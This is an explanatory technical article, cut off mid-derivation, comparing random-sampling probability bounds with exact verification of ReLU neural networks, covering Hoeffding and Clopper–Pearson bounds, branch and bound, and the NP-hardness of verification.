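# Sampling bounds and exact verification of neural networks: why their costs differ and what each can certify

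## What does each method claim about a network?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into another, such as a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs fit a finite set of examples, but doesn't guarantee how it will behave on other inputs. Two families of methods are meant to provide a guarantee after training. Statistical testing means running the trained network on randomly drawn inputs and inferring from the results how often it breaks a rule. Exact verification means trying to prove mathematically that the network never breaks the rule on a given set of inputs.

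A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 prototype networks for it, which read the speed and course of two aircraft and advise either "clear of conflict" or a turn. They proved, for instance, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. An engineer could also simulate a few hundred thousand random encounters and count the bad advisories. This would estimate how often bad advisories occur rather than determine whether any are possible, so the results of the two methods can both be correct even when they seem to conflict.

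### A network small enough to compute by hand

Much of the theory concerns ReLU networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each hidden neuron forms a weighted sum z of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant (the bias), and passes on max(0, z). This function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The output layer usually forms weighted sums only. If vᵢ is the list of values in hidden layer i, with weight matrix Wᵢ and biases bᵢ, then

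vᵢ = max(0, Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), entry by entry, starting from the input v₀ = x.

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

For the input (0.7, 0.2), the weighted sums are 0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns them into 0.5 and 0, and the output is 0.5. For (0.2, 0.7), the two sums are swapped and the output is again 0.5, because the network computes the distance between x₁ and x₂, |x₁ − x₂|. On each side of the line x₁ = x₂, one neuron is on and the other is off, so the network is linear there and bends only on the line itself, where the neurons switch.

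### Two claims about the same rule

A property is a yes/no condition on a network's input and output. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write it as the implication that if the input x is in a set X, then the output f(x) is in a set Y. A violation, or counterexample, is an input in X whose output is outside Y. For an image classifier, X might contain every image within distance r of a given photograph, and Y every output in which the photograph's correct label has the highest score. For the small network, let X be the unit square and the property be y ≤ 0.9. The input (1, 0) is a violation because it gives y = 1.

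Write ψ(x) = 1 if x is a violation and ψ(x) = 0 if it is not. The universal claim is that X contains no violation:

for all x in X, ψ(x) = 0.

Exact verifiers check whether any input makes a network violate a stated property. In the annual competition for these tools, each task consists of a network, a condition on its input and output, and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The task file describes a violation, and the property holds if no input fits that description. When tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, since it can produce the offending input. Anyone can check that input by running the network on it, but there is no similarly quick check for a verdict that the property holds.

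The probability claim needs one more ingredient, an input distribution D, which is the rule by which test inputs are drawn. Once D is fixed, the network has a violation probability p, and the claim is that p does not exceed some threshold θ:

p = Pr[ψ(x) = 1] for x drawn from D, and p ≤ θ.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues proposed p as a measure of robustness in this form in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). For the small network with D uniform on the unit square, the violations of y ≤ 0.9 fill two corner triangles with legs of length 0.1 and a total area of 0.01, so p = 1%. If x₁ is still drawn uniformly but x₂ is then drawn from the points of the unit interval within 0.1 of x₁, the output never exceeds 0.1 and p falls to zero, although the network and the property are the same. A value of p therefore means nothing without a stated D. The real input distribution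 may also differ from the D that a tester chose. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists this as a weakness of probabilistic guarantees, along with their tendency to miss rare events.

The weaker claim can be useful because a yes/no verifier doesn't show how often a network fails. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, give another network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, whose output is supposed to stay at or above zero on the unit square. At the input (1, 0), its weighted sums are 5 and −1, the ReLU leaves 5 and 0, and the output is −5. On a grid with spacing 0.01, they counted 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, a rate of 87.7%. A yes/no verifier returns "violated" for both this network and the one that fails on 1% of the square. Webb and colleagues argue that this verdict is nearly certain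 in practice, because a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car will almost certainly have some violation, and the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is fit for the road.

The violation rate does not show where the violations lie. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua et al., 2020) illustrates this with two classifiers around the same input. The first classifier's nearest violation is farther from the input, but it has more violations overall. Random noise therefore causes the first to fail more often, while an attacker who can make only small changes does better against the second. Which classifier is safer depends on where the inputs come from, so neither the violation rate nor the distance to the nearest violation is enough to decide.

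The universal claim is logically stronger. If X contains no violation, then p = 0 for every D that draws from X, but the converse can fail. Suppose the small network must keep y strictly below 1. The only violations are at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a uniform draw from the square hits either corner with probability zero, so p = 0 even though the universal claim is false. Webb and colleagues treat a violation probability of exactly zero as the counterpart of a formally verified network. The two are equivalent when X is finite and D gives every input a positive probability. Otherwise, p = 0 may not rule out violations.

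### When to believe the answer

A verifier can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" for a property that does not hold. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A complete verifier is a sound verifier that, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a violation. Exact verification uses a complete verifier.

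The small network shows the difference between soundness and completeness. Each hidden neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that bounds the neurons one at a time concludes that y is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it ignores that the two neurons are never on together. If the property is y ≤ 1.5, the verifier therefore has to return "unknown", although the property holds. A complete verifier can prove the property by taking the cases x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ separately and finding y ≤ 1 in each. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the terms in this way, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. Under that definition, a program that searches for violations and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, though it is not sound.

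Testing has its own version of soundness, which allows for an unrepresentative sample. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, require that whenever p exceeds θ, the procedure accepts the claim p ≤ θ with probability at most δ, which gives a confidence of 1 − δ. While p describes inputs drawn from D, δ describes the random draw of the sample. It bounds how often the procedure wrongly accepts the claim over many repetitions, not the probability that one particular verdict is wrong.

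Sampling can miss violations by chance. The small network violates the rule y ≤ 0.9 with probability p = 1%, so 100 independent tests show no violation with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. A tester who announced "p is at most 0.5%" whenever 100 tests showed no violation would be wrong about this network in more than a third of attempts. Li and colleagues therefore let their procedure return an inconclusive verdict when the sample is too small to support either conclusion.

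The two methods can also describe different objects. Exact proofs usually treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds, so its result depends on the precision and the order of operations. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. They built networks that detect these features of the machine's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested proved bounds that did not hold for the deployed program. Part of the remedy is to state which arithmetic a proof is about. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, added number types for this purpose to the language used to specify properties for verification tools.

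Random tests run the program itself, rounding included, so their conclusions apply to it directly as long as the test machine behaves like the one in use. Compilers that speed up a network reorder its arithmetic, so Li and colleagues used random tests to check how often the compiled version gives a different label from the original network on small random perturbations of an input. Of 840 checks with θ set to one in a thousand, 817 ended in acceptance, 19 were inconclusive and 4 ended in rejection. An acceptance does not show that the two versions agree on every input.

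### One bad input among 2¹⁰⁰

The difference between the claims is easiest to see in a network that reads 100 bits and misbehaves on exactly one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. A single ReLU neuron is enough to build it. Choose a secret string s of 100 bits. Give the neuron weight +1 for each position where s has a 1 and weight −1 for each position where s has a 0, and set the bias to 1 minus the number of ones in s. The weighted sum is then

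z = 1 − (number of positions where x differs from s).

If x = s, the output max(0, z) is 1. For every other string the output is 0, because one wrong bit lowers z to 0 and more wrong bits make it negative. The property we consider is that the output is 0.

The universal claim is false, because s is a violation. Under the uniform distribution on all strings of 100 bits, p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the probability claim is true for every threshold θ from 1 down to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Suppose a tester draws ten million strings, sees no violation, and reports with 99% confidence that p is at most one in a million. That report is correct, and so is an exact verifier that returns "violated" with s as its evidence. Finding s is easy in this one-neuron version, since it can be read from the signs of the weights, but a designer could hide the same comparison in a much larger network without changing the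 truth of either claim. The two verdicts would agree only if D changed. For example, if half of all inputs came from someone who knew s and typed it in, p would be one half and a few tests would probably find the violation.

Here one could in principle try all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs and settle the universal claim that way. With real-valued inputs even this route is closed to a tester who cannot see the weights. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) contains a short proof for networks with one input between 0 and 1. Three ReLU neurons can form a tent, a function that rises to a peak at a chosen point c and is zero everywhere beyond a distance w from it:

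max(0, x − c + w) − 2·max(0, x − c) + max(0, x − c − w).

Any finite set of test inputs leaves gaps, and a network's output can form a narrow tent inside a gap, rising from zero to a positive peak and falling back to zero. Two networks with different tents in the gaps give the same outputs on every test but compute different functions. If the property forbids positive outputs, a network with such a tent violates it but gives the same test results as a network that always outputs zero, which satisfies it.

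For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) also planted rare faults in networks on purpose. They trained 26 networks to give the wrong label on certain chosen inputs and to resist the usual searches for violations everywhere else. After discarding the cases where a stronger search found a violation, they had 206 hidden violations that they knew existed. A verifier that returns "holds" on one of these cases has a bug, and they found such bugs in three established tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A proof that an algorithm is sound therefore does not show that the code implementing it is sound.

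The claims also differ in how much computation it takes to establish them. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. It gives the number of random tests needed to estimate p to within a tolerance ε at confidence 1 − δ, and that number depends only on ε and δ. It is therefore the same for the single neuron above as for the image classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units that Baluta and colleagues tested. Exact verification can take time exponential in the number of unstable neurons, which are those whose on/off state the verifier's bounds leave undecided. With k unstable neurons, a solver that works through them case by case may face as many as 2ᵏ cases.

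## Why does the number of tests not depend on the size of the input or the network?

A random test either finds a violation or doesn't, and if the input is drawn from D, the chance of a violation is p. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) applies to any series of independent trials like these. Its proof uses no information about the network except p, which drops out in the last steps.

### From tests to coin flips

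Draw n inputs x₁, …, xₙ independently from D and let Xᵢ = ψ(xᵢ), which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The natural estimate of p is the observed share of violations,

p̂ = (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n.

The proof below bounds the probability that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more. It follows Lugosi's proof in *Concentration-of-measure inequalities* (2004), simplified for outcomes of 0 and 1.

Pick any number s > 0. Because the exponential function is increasing, p̂ − p ≥ ε holds exactly when

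exp(s[(X₁ − p) + … + (Xₙ − p)]) ≥ exp(snε).

The exponential turns a sum into a product, which will be easier to average. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability of this event. If a random quantity Y is never negative, Pr[Y ≥ a] is at most E[Y]/a, where E[Y] is the average value of Y, because the cases with Y ≥ a already contribute at least a·Pr[Y ≥ a] to that average. Hence

Pr[p̂ − p ≥ ε] ≤ exp(−snε) · E[exp(s[(X₁ − p) + … + (Xₙ − p)])].

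Since the draws are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. All n factors are the same, so the right-hand side becomes exp(−snε)·M(s)ⁿ, with

M(s) = p·exp(s(1 − p)) + (1 − p)·exp(−sp).

M(s) is an average over two cases, a violation with probability p and no violation with probability 1 − p. At this step, the architecture, the weights and the number of inputs therefore affect M(s) only through p. Networks with the same p have the same M(s), as does a biased coin that lands heads with probability p.

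The tester doesn't know p, so the proof has to remove it as well. Let

φ(s) = ln M(s) = −ps + ln(1 − p + p·eˢ).

Both φ and its first derivative are 0 at s = 0. The second derivative is q(1 − q), where q = p·eˢ/(1 − p + p·eˢ). Since q lies between 0 and 1, q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, φ(s) ≤ s²/8 for every p. The probability of overestimating p by ε or more is therefore at most exp(−snε + ns²/8).

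This holds for every positive s, so we can choose the one that gives the smallest bound, s = 4ε, which makes the exponent −2nε². The same argument with 1 − Xᵢ in place of Xᵢ covers underestimates, and adding the two probabilities gives

Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ ε] ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Lugosi credits Chernoff and Okamoto with earlier proofs for 0/1 outcomes. Hoeffding's version also covers graded outcomes, such as scores between 0 and 1. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's bounds until 1995.

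### How many tests are enough

Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and solving for n gives the number of tests:

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

| Error tolerance ε | δ = 0.01 (99% confidence) | δ = 10⁻⁶ (99.9999% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26,492 | 72,544 |
| 0.001 | 2,649,159 | 7,254,329 |

The number of tests depends on δ, the risk of error, only through a logarithm, so reducing that risk from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only 2.7 times as many tests. Reducing the tolerance has a much larger effect, and a tolerance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

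The formula is still in use. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) uses it to decide how many samples its tool, RNN-ProVe, needs. The tool estimates how often a network with memory chooses an undesired action, which the paper shows is intractable to compute exactly.

### Why a grid fails where random points work

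Spreading the tests evenly over a grid with 10 points per axis would take 10ᵈ tests for a network with d inputs. That is 100 tests for the two-input network above and 10⁷⁸⁴ for a network whose input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

A cleverer arrangement of fixed points would not help much. In 1959 Nikolai Bakhvalov studied how to find a function's average over a d-dimensional cube from its values at n points, when the function's partial derivatives up to order r stay within a fixed bound. For any n points, some function in this class has a true average that differs from the average of its n observed values by more than a constant times n^(−r/d). When d is large, that error hardly shrinks as n grows. The proof, which Novak (2014) sketches in *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration*, uses 2n small bumps in separate parts of the cube. The n points can touch at most n of them,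 and flipping the untouched bumps from positive to negative changes the true average without changing any observed value.

Suppose the value of a function with d inputs never changes by more than the largest change in any single input. Novak reports that the smallest error anyone can guarantee for such functions with mᵈ fixed points is d/(2d + 2) divided by m, and that a regular grid achieves it. With 100 inputs, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes five points per axis, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹ points in total.

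The function ψ is less smooth than any of these, because it jumps between 0 and 1. Fixed test inputs can miss much more than a narrow tent. If a network obeys the rule only in a tiny neighbourhood of each test input, the tests find no violations even though p is close to 1.

Random tests avoid this because, as Owen (2026) explains in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*, random sampling assumes that the function is fixed before anyone draws the points, whereas Bakhvalov's theorem allows an adversary to choose the function after seeing them. A network built around the gaps in one set of points gains no advantage against a fresh set. The typical error of the estimate (the root mean square) is then √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most 1/(2√n), a bound that does not depend on d.

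A better randomised method can beat 1/√n when the function is smooth, but the gain fades as the number of inputs, d, grows. Bakhvalov found that the best possible error for smooth functions shrinks like n^(−r/d − 1/2), where r measures smoothness, so a large d leaves roughly 1/√n. For functions that only have to stay between −1 and 1, Novak also reports Mathé's result that no randomised method that learns about the function only by evaluating it can guarantee a typical error below 1/(1 + √n) for all of them. Needing about four times as many tests to halve the error is therefore not a weakness of Hoeffding's proof. The gain can be larger for smooth functions with few inputs. Owen took five engineering formulas with 6 to 10 inputs and tested random point sets that fill space more evenly than independent draws. With 10 sets of 1,024 points, they reduced the variance of the estimate by factors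 from 3.4 to about two million.

### Using the number of violations

Hoeffding's bound replaces q(1 − q) with its maximum of 1/4, which makes it pessimistic when violations are rare. Suppose 26,492 tests of the small network find 265 violations, about 1%. The 99% confidence interval for p from Hoeffding's inequality is then 0 to 2%, which is wide for so many tests.

The number of violations in n independent tests has a known distribution, the binomial, and Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, used it directly. Let X be the random number of violations and x the number that the tester observed. The upper limit p_U is the value of p at which x or fewer violations would have probability δ/2, and the lower limit p_L is the value at which x or more would have that probability:

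Pr[X ≤ x] = δ/2 when p = p_U,
Pr[X ≥ x] = δ/2 when p = p_L.

If x = 0, the lower limit is 0, and if x = n, the upper limit is 1. For 265 violations in 26,492 tests, the 99% interval runs from about 0.85% to 1.17%.

The true p lies above p_U only if the observed count is so low that, under p, a count that low or lower has probability below δ/2. The chance of drawing any such count is therefore below δ/2. By the same argument, p lies below p_L with probability below δ/2, so the interval misses p with probability at most δ. Statisticians call such an interval exact because the guarantee holds for every sample size, not only in the limit of large samples. *Exact, narrow and fast*, a 2026 paper on the Gaffke interval, extends this guarantee to graded scores.

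Exact confidence intervals are wider than approximate ones. In simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals contained the true value more than 95% of the time in almost every setting, while intervals from the textbook formula based on the normal distribution consistently contained it less than 95% of the time. When the tests find no violations, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width at p = 0, as if the tests had proved the universal claim. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the normal approximation for fewer than a few hundred data points, and some regulators insist on exact intervals, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013).

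When the tests find no violation, the calculation fits on one line. The probability of that outcome is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a tester who wants to show p ≤ θ needs enough tests that

(1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ δ.

For θ = 1% and δ = 0.01, this takes 459 tests if none finds a violation. After n clean tests, the upper limit on p is 1 − δ^(1/n). After 26,492 clean tests, it is about 0.017%, or one in 5,750.

*Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) applies this limit to 60 simulation runs without an error and obtains an error rate of at most 4.87% at 95% confidence. A two-sided interval reserves half of δ for the lower limit, even though that limit is already zero. Its upper limit is therefore 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 5.96% for 60 runs. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) uses this formula. A tester who cares only about the upper limit should use the one-sided version. In either version, the required number of tests without an error grows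 roughly as 1/θ, so showing that failures are very rare takes many tests.

### The cost of each test

A larger network does make each test slower. Baluta and colleagues cite 70.9 milliseconds per input for a 152-layer image classifier. At that speed, running 26,492 tests one after another takes about half an hour, and running 2.65 million takes 52 hours. Running inputs in batches is faster, and they measured an average of 3 milliseconds per input on their own large classifiers. Drawing the inputs and checking the outputs also takes time, especially if a person checks them.

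When Baluta and colleagues introduced their testing tool PROVERO in 2020, they calculated that direct estimation could take over 55 million tests and 1,083 hours on a graphics processor. They wanted to distinguish p ≤ θ from p > θ + η with η = 0.001 and 99% confidence, which requires estimating p to within η/2, or 0.0005. The number of tests is this high largely because they used a loose form of Chernoff's bound, 12·ln(1/δ)/η². Hoeffding's inequality achieves the same precision with 10.6 million tests.

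PROVERO reduces the number of samples further by starting with easier checks. Suppose θ = 0.1 and the true p is 0.3. Showing that p is above 0.1 takes far fewer samples than estimating p to within a twentieth of a percentage point. The tool first checks whether p lies on one side or the other of a wide interval, and halves the interval towards θ only if the result is inconclusive. In this example it needs 4,246 samples. On small classifiers of handwritten digits, it used 27 times fewer samples than the 12·ln(1/δ)/η² formula with η = 0.01, and 687 times fewer with η = 0.001. On five large image classifiers, the reduction was 74-fold. If p is very close to θ, the reduction is small or zero.

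Each of these interval tests could give a wrong answer, so PROVERO divides δ by the maximum number it might run. By the union bound, the probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the tests' error probabilities, which is at most δ.

### What the bound takes for granted

The draws have to be independent. If a tester takes 265 photographs and makes 100 nearly identical copies of each, the network runs 26,500 times, but the estimate may be no better than one from 265 tests. In that case, Hoeffding's tolerance at 99% confidence is ten percentage points instead of one. Baluta and colleagues point out that the network must also not carry information over from one test to the next. Draws without replacement from a finite pool are not strictly independent, but Lugosi notes that Hoeffding proved the same bounds for them.

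The inputs must also be drawn from the D named in the claim. Marzari and Marchesini found that drawing their networks' internal memory states uniformly from all conceivable ones gave inaccurate estimates, because most of those states never arise when the network runs. They therefore trained a classifier to recognise the states that do arise, and sampled from those. No number of tests drawn from D gives a guarantee about inputs from elsewhere, such as those an attacker picks.

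Finally, the network has to be fixed before the tests, or at least chosen without using them. A network that has memorised the test inputs can pass every test and fail on almost everything else. If the same sample serves for both training and testing, the guarantee must hold for every network that training could have produced. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows the standard proof, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to one network and then the union bound to all of them. With M possible settings of the weights, a one-sided guarantee takes

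n ≥ ln(M/δ)/(2ε²)

tests, and the size of the network is back in the formula. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has M = 2^16,000,000 possible settings. For ε = 0.01, the formula asks for about 55 billion tests, and twice as many weights would double that. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, call such bounds vacuous for neural networks. They remove M by assuming that nobody used the test sample to choose the weights, which is the reason for keeping a separate test set.

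Testing many properties of one fixed network is much cheaper. For m properties, dividing δ by m gives

n ≥ ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²),

and the same n inputs can serve for all of them, since the union bound does not require the errors to be independent of each other. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, ten properties take 38,005 tests, a thousand take 61,031 and a million take 95,570. All the estimates are then within the tolerance at once with 99% confidence. Without the correction there is no such guarantee. *Scoring What Matters* warns that three separate 95% intervals need not all be right 95% of the time, and the union bound guarantees only 85%. The correction also allows a tester to look at the results and then report whichever property came out best, as long as it was on the original list.

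Stopping early needs similar care. A tester who checks the interval after every test and stops as soon as it looks good is more likely to get a favourable result by chance. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain that an ordinary interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. They instead use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, all contain the true value. A simpler solution is to plan ten checks and give each a tenth of δ. The tolerance of one percentage point then requires 38,005 tests instead of 26,492.

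### What 99% confidence refers to

Clopper and Pearson defined confidence as the share of repeated samples for which the interval contains the true p. Confidence of 99% therefore doesn't mean there is a 99% probability that this network is safe, or even that its p is below the threshold.

A rule that certifies p ≤ 1% whenever 459 tests find no violation has δ = 0.01. If one company submits 10,000 networks whose p is just above 1%, about 100 of them pass by luck, and all of those certificates are wrong. If another company submits 10,000 networks with p = 0, all of them pass, and every certificate is right. The rule's guarantee holds in both cases, but the chance that a certified network meets the threshold is 0% for the first company and 100% for the second. To calculate that chance for a particular network, a tester also needs an assumption about how p varies among submitted networks.

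A very small δ can also give a false sense of security. Choosing δ = 10⁻⁶ limits the risk of an unlucky sample to one in a million, but it doesn't reduce the risk of a bug in the program that checks the outputs or of a D that doesn't match real use. Either could easily be more likely than one in a million. In practice, it is also an assumption that the draws are random, since they usually come from a computer program. *Manifold Hypothesis*, for instance, states that it has no formal proof of the accuracy of its random number generator.

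## Why can exact verification take exponential time?

An exact verifier has to account for every input in X, and a ReLU network computes a different linear function for each combination of neurons that are on. Most of the work in an exact proof is finding which combinations can occur and what the network outputs under each.

### Stable and unstable neurons

A verifier usually starts by calculating lower and upper limits, L and U, on every neuron's weighted sum z. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, takes the extremes of each term separately. If the input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, U uses uᵢ where the weight is positive and lᵢ where it is negative, and L does the reverse. If L ≥ 0, the neuron is on for every input in X and outputs z. If U ≤ 0, it is off for every input in X and outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable. If L < 0 < U, the neuron is unstable, because the limits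 leave open whether it is on or off.

The two-neuron network with output |x₁ − x₂| has weighted sums z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁. How many of its neurons are unstable depends on the input set:

| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Limits on z₁ | Limits on z₂ | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.8 to −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.7 | −0.1 to 0.8 | −0.8 to 0.1 | 2 |
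| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 |

On the first input set, the output is x₁ − x₂ everywhere, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.8, which completes the proof. Raising the upper bound on x₂ by 0.3 makes both neurons unstable.

The count also depends on how tight the limits are. Suppose a second layer contains the neuron max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1.5). On the unit square, interval arithmetic puts h₁ and h₂ between 0 and 1 and the new weighted sum between −1.5 and 0.5, so the neuron counts as unstable. But h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 1, so the neuron is always off, and tighter limits would remove it from the count.

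### One linear program for each pattern

An activation pattern sets every unstable neuron to on or off. A neuron that is on adds the constraint z ≥ 0 and outputs z, while one that is off adds the constraint z ≤ 0 and outputs 0. Under a fixed pattern, the network is a linear function of its input, and the inputs that fit the pattern are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. If linear inequalities also describe X, finding the largest output under this pattern is a linear program, which known algorithms can solve in time polynomial in its size.

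On the unit square, the small network has four patterns. With the first neuron on and the second off, the program maximises x₁ − x₂ subject to x₁ ≥ x₂, and the answer is 1, at (1, 0). With the first off and the second on, the answer is also 1, at (0, 1). The patterns with both neurons on or both off allow only points on the line x₁ = x₂, where the output is 0. The network's exact maximum is the largest of the four answers, 1.

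With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ such programs. For k = 10 that is 1,024 programs, which is manageable even for a network with a million stable neurons. For k = 50 there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and a computer that solved a million programs a second would need about 36 years. Ten more unstable neurons would raise the time to about 36,500 years.

### Searching the cases without listing them

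Verifiers avoid listing all the patterns by giving the whole problem to a search procedure. One way is to write it as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, writes out the usual encoding. An unstable neuron with limits L and U and output h gets a switch variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

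h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U·a, h ≤ z − L·(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. The four inequalities therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly.

A solver first relaxes the problem by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. This leaves a single linear program that allows everything the network can do and some things it can't, so its maximum is never below the true one. In the relaxed version, h can be anywhere from max(0, z) up to

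U·(z − L)/(U − L),

which is the straight line from 0 at z = L to U at z = U. The permitted pairs (z, h) fill a triangle. For the small network on the unit square, L = −1 and U = 1, so h₁ ≤ (z₁ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2. Because z₂ = −z₁, the two limits add up to 1. A single linear program thus proves y ≤ 1.5, which interval arithmetic left undecided, and no case analysis is necessary.

If the relaxation is inconclusive, branch and bound continues the search. The verifier picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into the case where it is on and the case where it is off, and computes a new bound for each. It discards any case where the bound proves the property holds. If the verifier finds a real violation, the search ends; otherwise, it keeps splitting the remaining cases. With k unstable neurons, the cases form a tree with up to 2ᵏ leaves, and discarding a case early removes everything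 below it. With 50 unstable neurons, discarding one case after ten splits eliminates 2⁴⁰ patterns, or about 1.1 trillion.

Tighter bounds let the verifier discard more of the tree. If it had used the correct but loose limits L = −10 and U = 10 for the small network, the triangles would only give y ≤ 10, and it would have to split. One split would be enough, because settling either neuron also settles the other and gives y ≤ 1. The order of the splits also affects how much of the tree the verifier can discard, so verifiers use scoring rules to estimate which neuron's split will improve the bound most.

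Tighter bounds leave fewer cases to check, but each case takes longer. Xu and colleagues replaced most of the linear programs with faster bounds that a graphics processor can compute for many cases in parallel, and on a few standard benchmarks this was about 30 times faster than basic branch and bound. They also showed that using only the faster bounds can make the verifier incomplete. Some combinations of on and off neurons are contradictory, so no input produces them. A linear program solver detects the contradiction, but the faster method may still return a bound for the impossible case. If that bound is too weak to prove the property, the verifier cannot decide whether the property holds, even after it has split every neuron. Xu and colleagues therefore kept the linear programs for the cases that need this check.

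### Encoding a logic puzzle in a network

There is strong evidence that no bound or splitting rule can keep the tree small for every network, because a verifier that was always fast could also quickly solve a famous logic problem called 3-SAT. The input to 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃". Each clause has three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

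NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" in polynomial time, and P is the class of those it can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so to show that verification is NP-hard, it is enough to translate any 3-SAT formula in polynomial time into a network and a property whose verification determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

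Soltanalian's translation uses four ReLU neurons per clause. Each logical variable Xᵢ becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The literal Xᵢ has the value ℓ = xᵢ, and "not Xᵢ" has the value ℓ = 1 − xᵢ. A clause with literal values ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ contributes

g_C = (2/3)·[max(0, ℓ₁ − 1/2) + max(0, ℓ₂ − 1/2) + max(0, ℓ₃ − 1/2)] − max(0, (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)/3 − 1/3).

For the clause "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", this gives:

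| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Literal values | First three neurons, times 2/3 | Fourth neuron | g_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (0.8, 0.3, 1) | 0.8, 0.3, 0 | 1/5 | 1/30 | 1/6 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

If every input is 0 or 1, a false clause contributes 0 to the network's output g, and a true clause contributes 1/3 whether one, two or three of its literals are true, because the fourth neuron subtracts the surplus. The output is the sum over all m clauses, so g is one third of the number of true clauses.

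The verifier, however, has to consider the whole cube, including inputs like 0.5 that are neither true nor false. The translation works only if such inputs can't produce a higher output. Let δ be the distance from a literal's variable to the nearer of 0 and 1. Since max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2 and |ℓ − 1/2| = 1/2 − δ,

(2/3)·max(0, ℓ − 1/2) = (ℓ − δ)/3.

Add this up over the three literals, write D for the sum of their three distances, and subtract the fourth neuron, which caps the average literal value at 1/3. The result is

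g_C = min((ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)/3, 1/3) − D/3.

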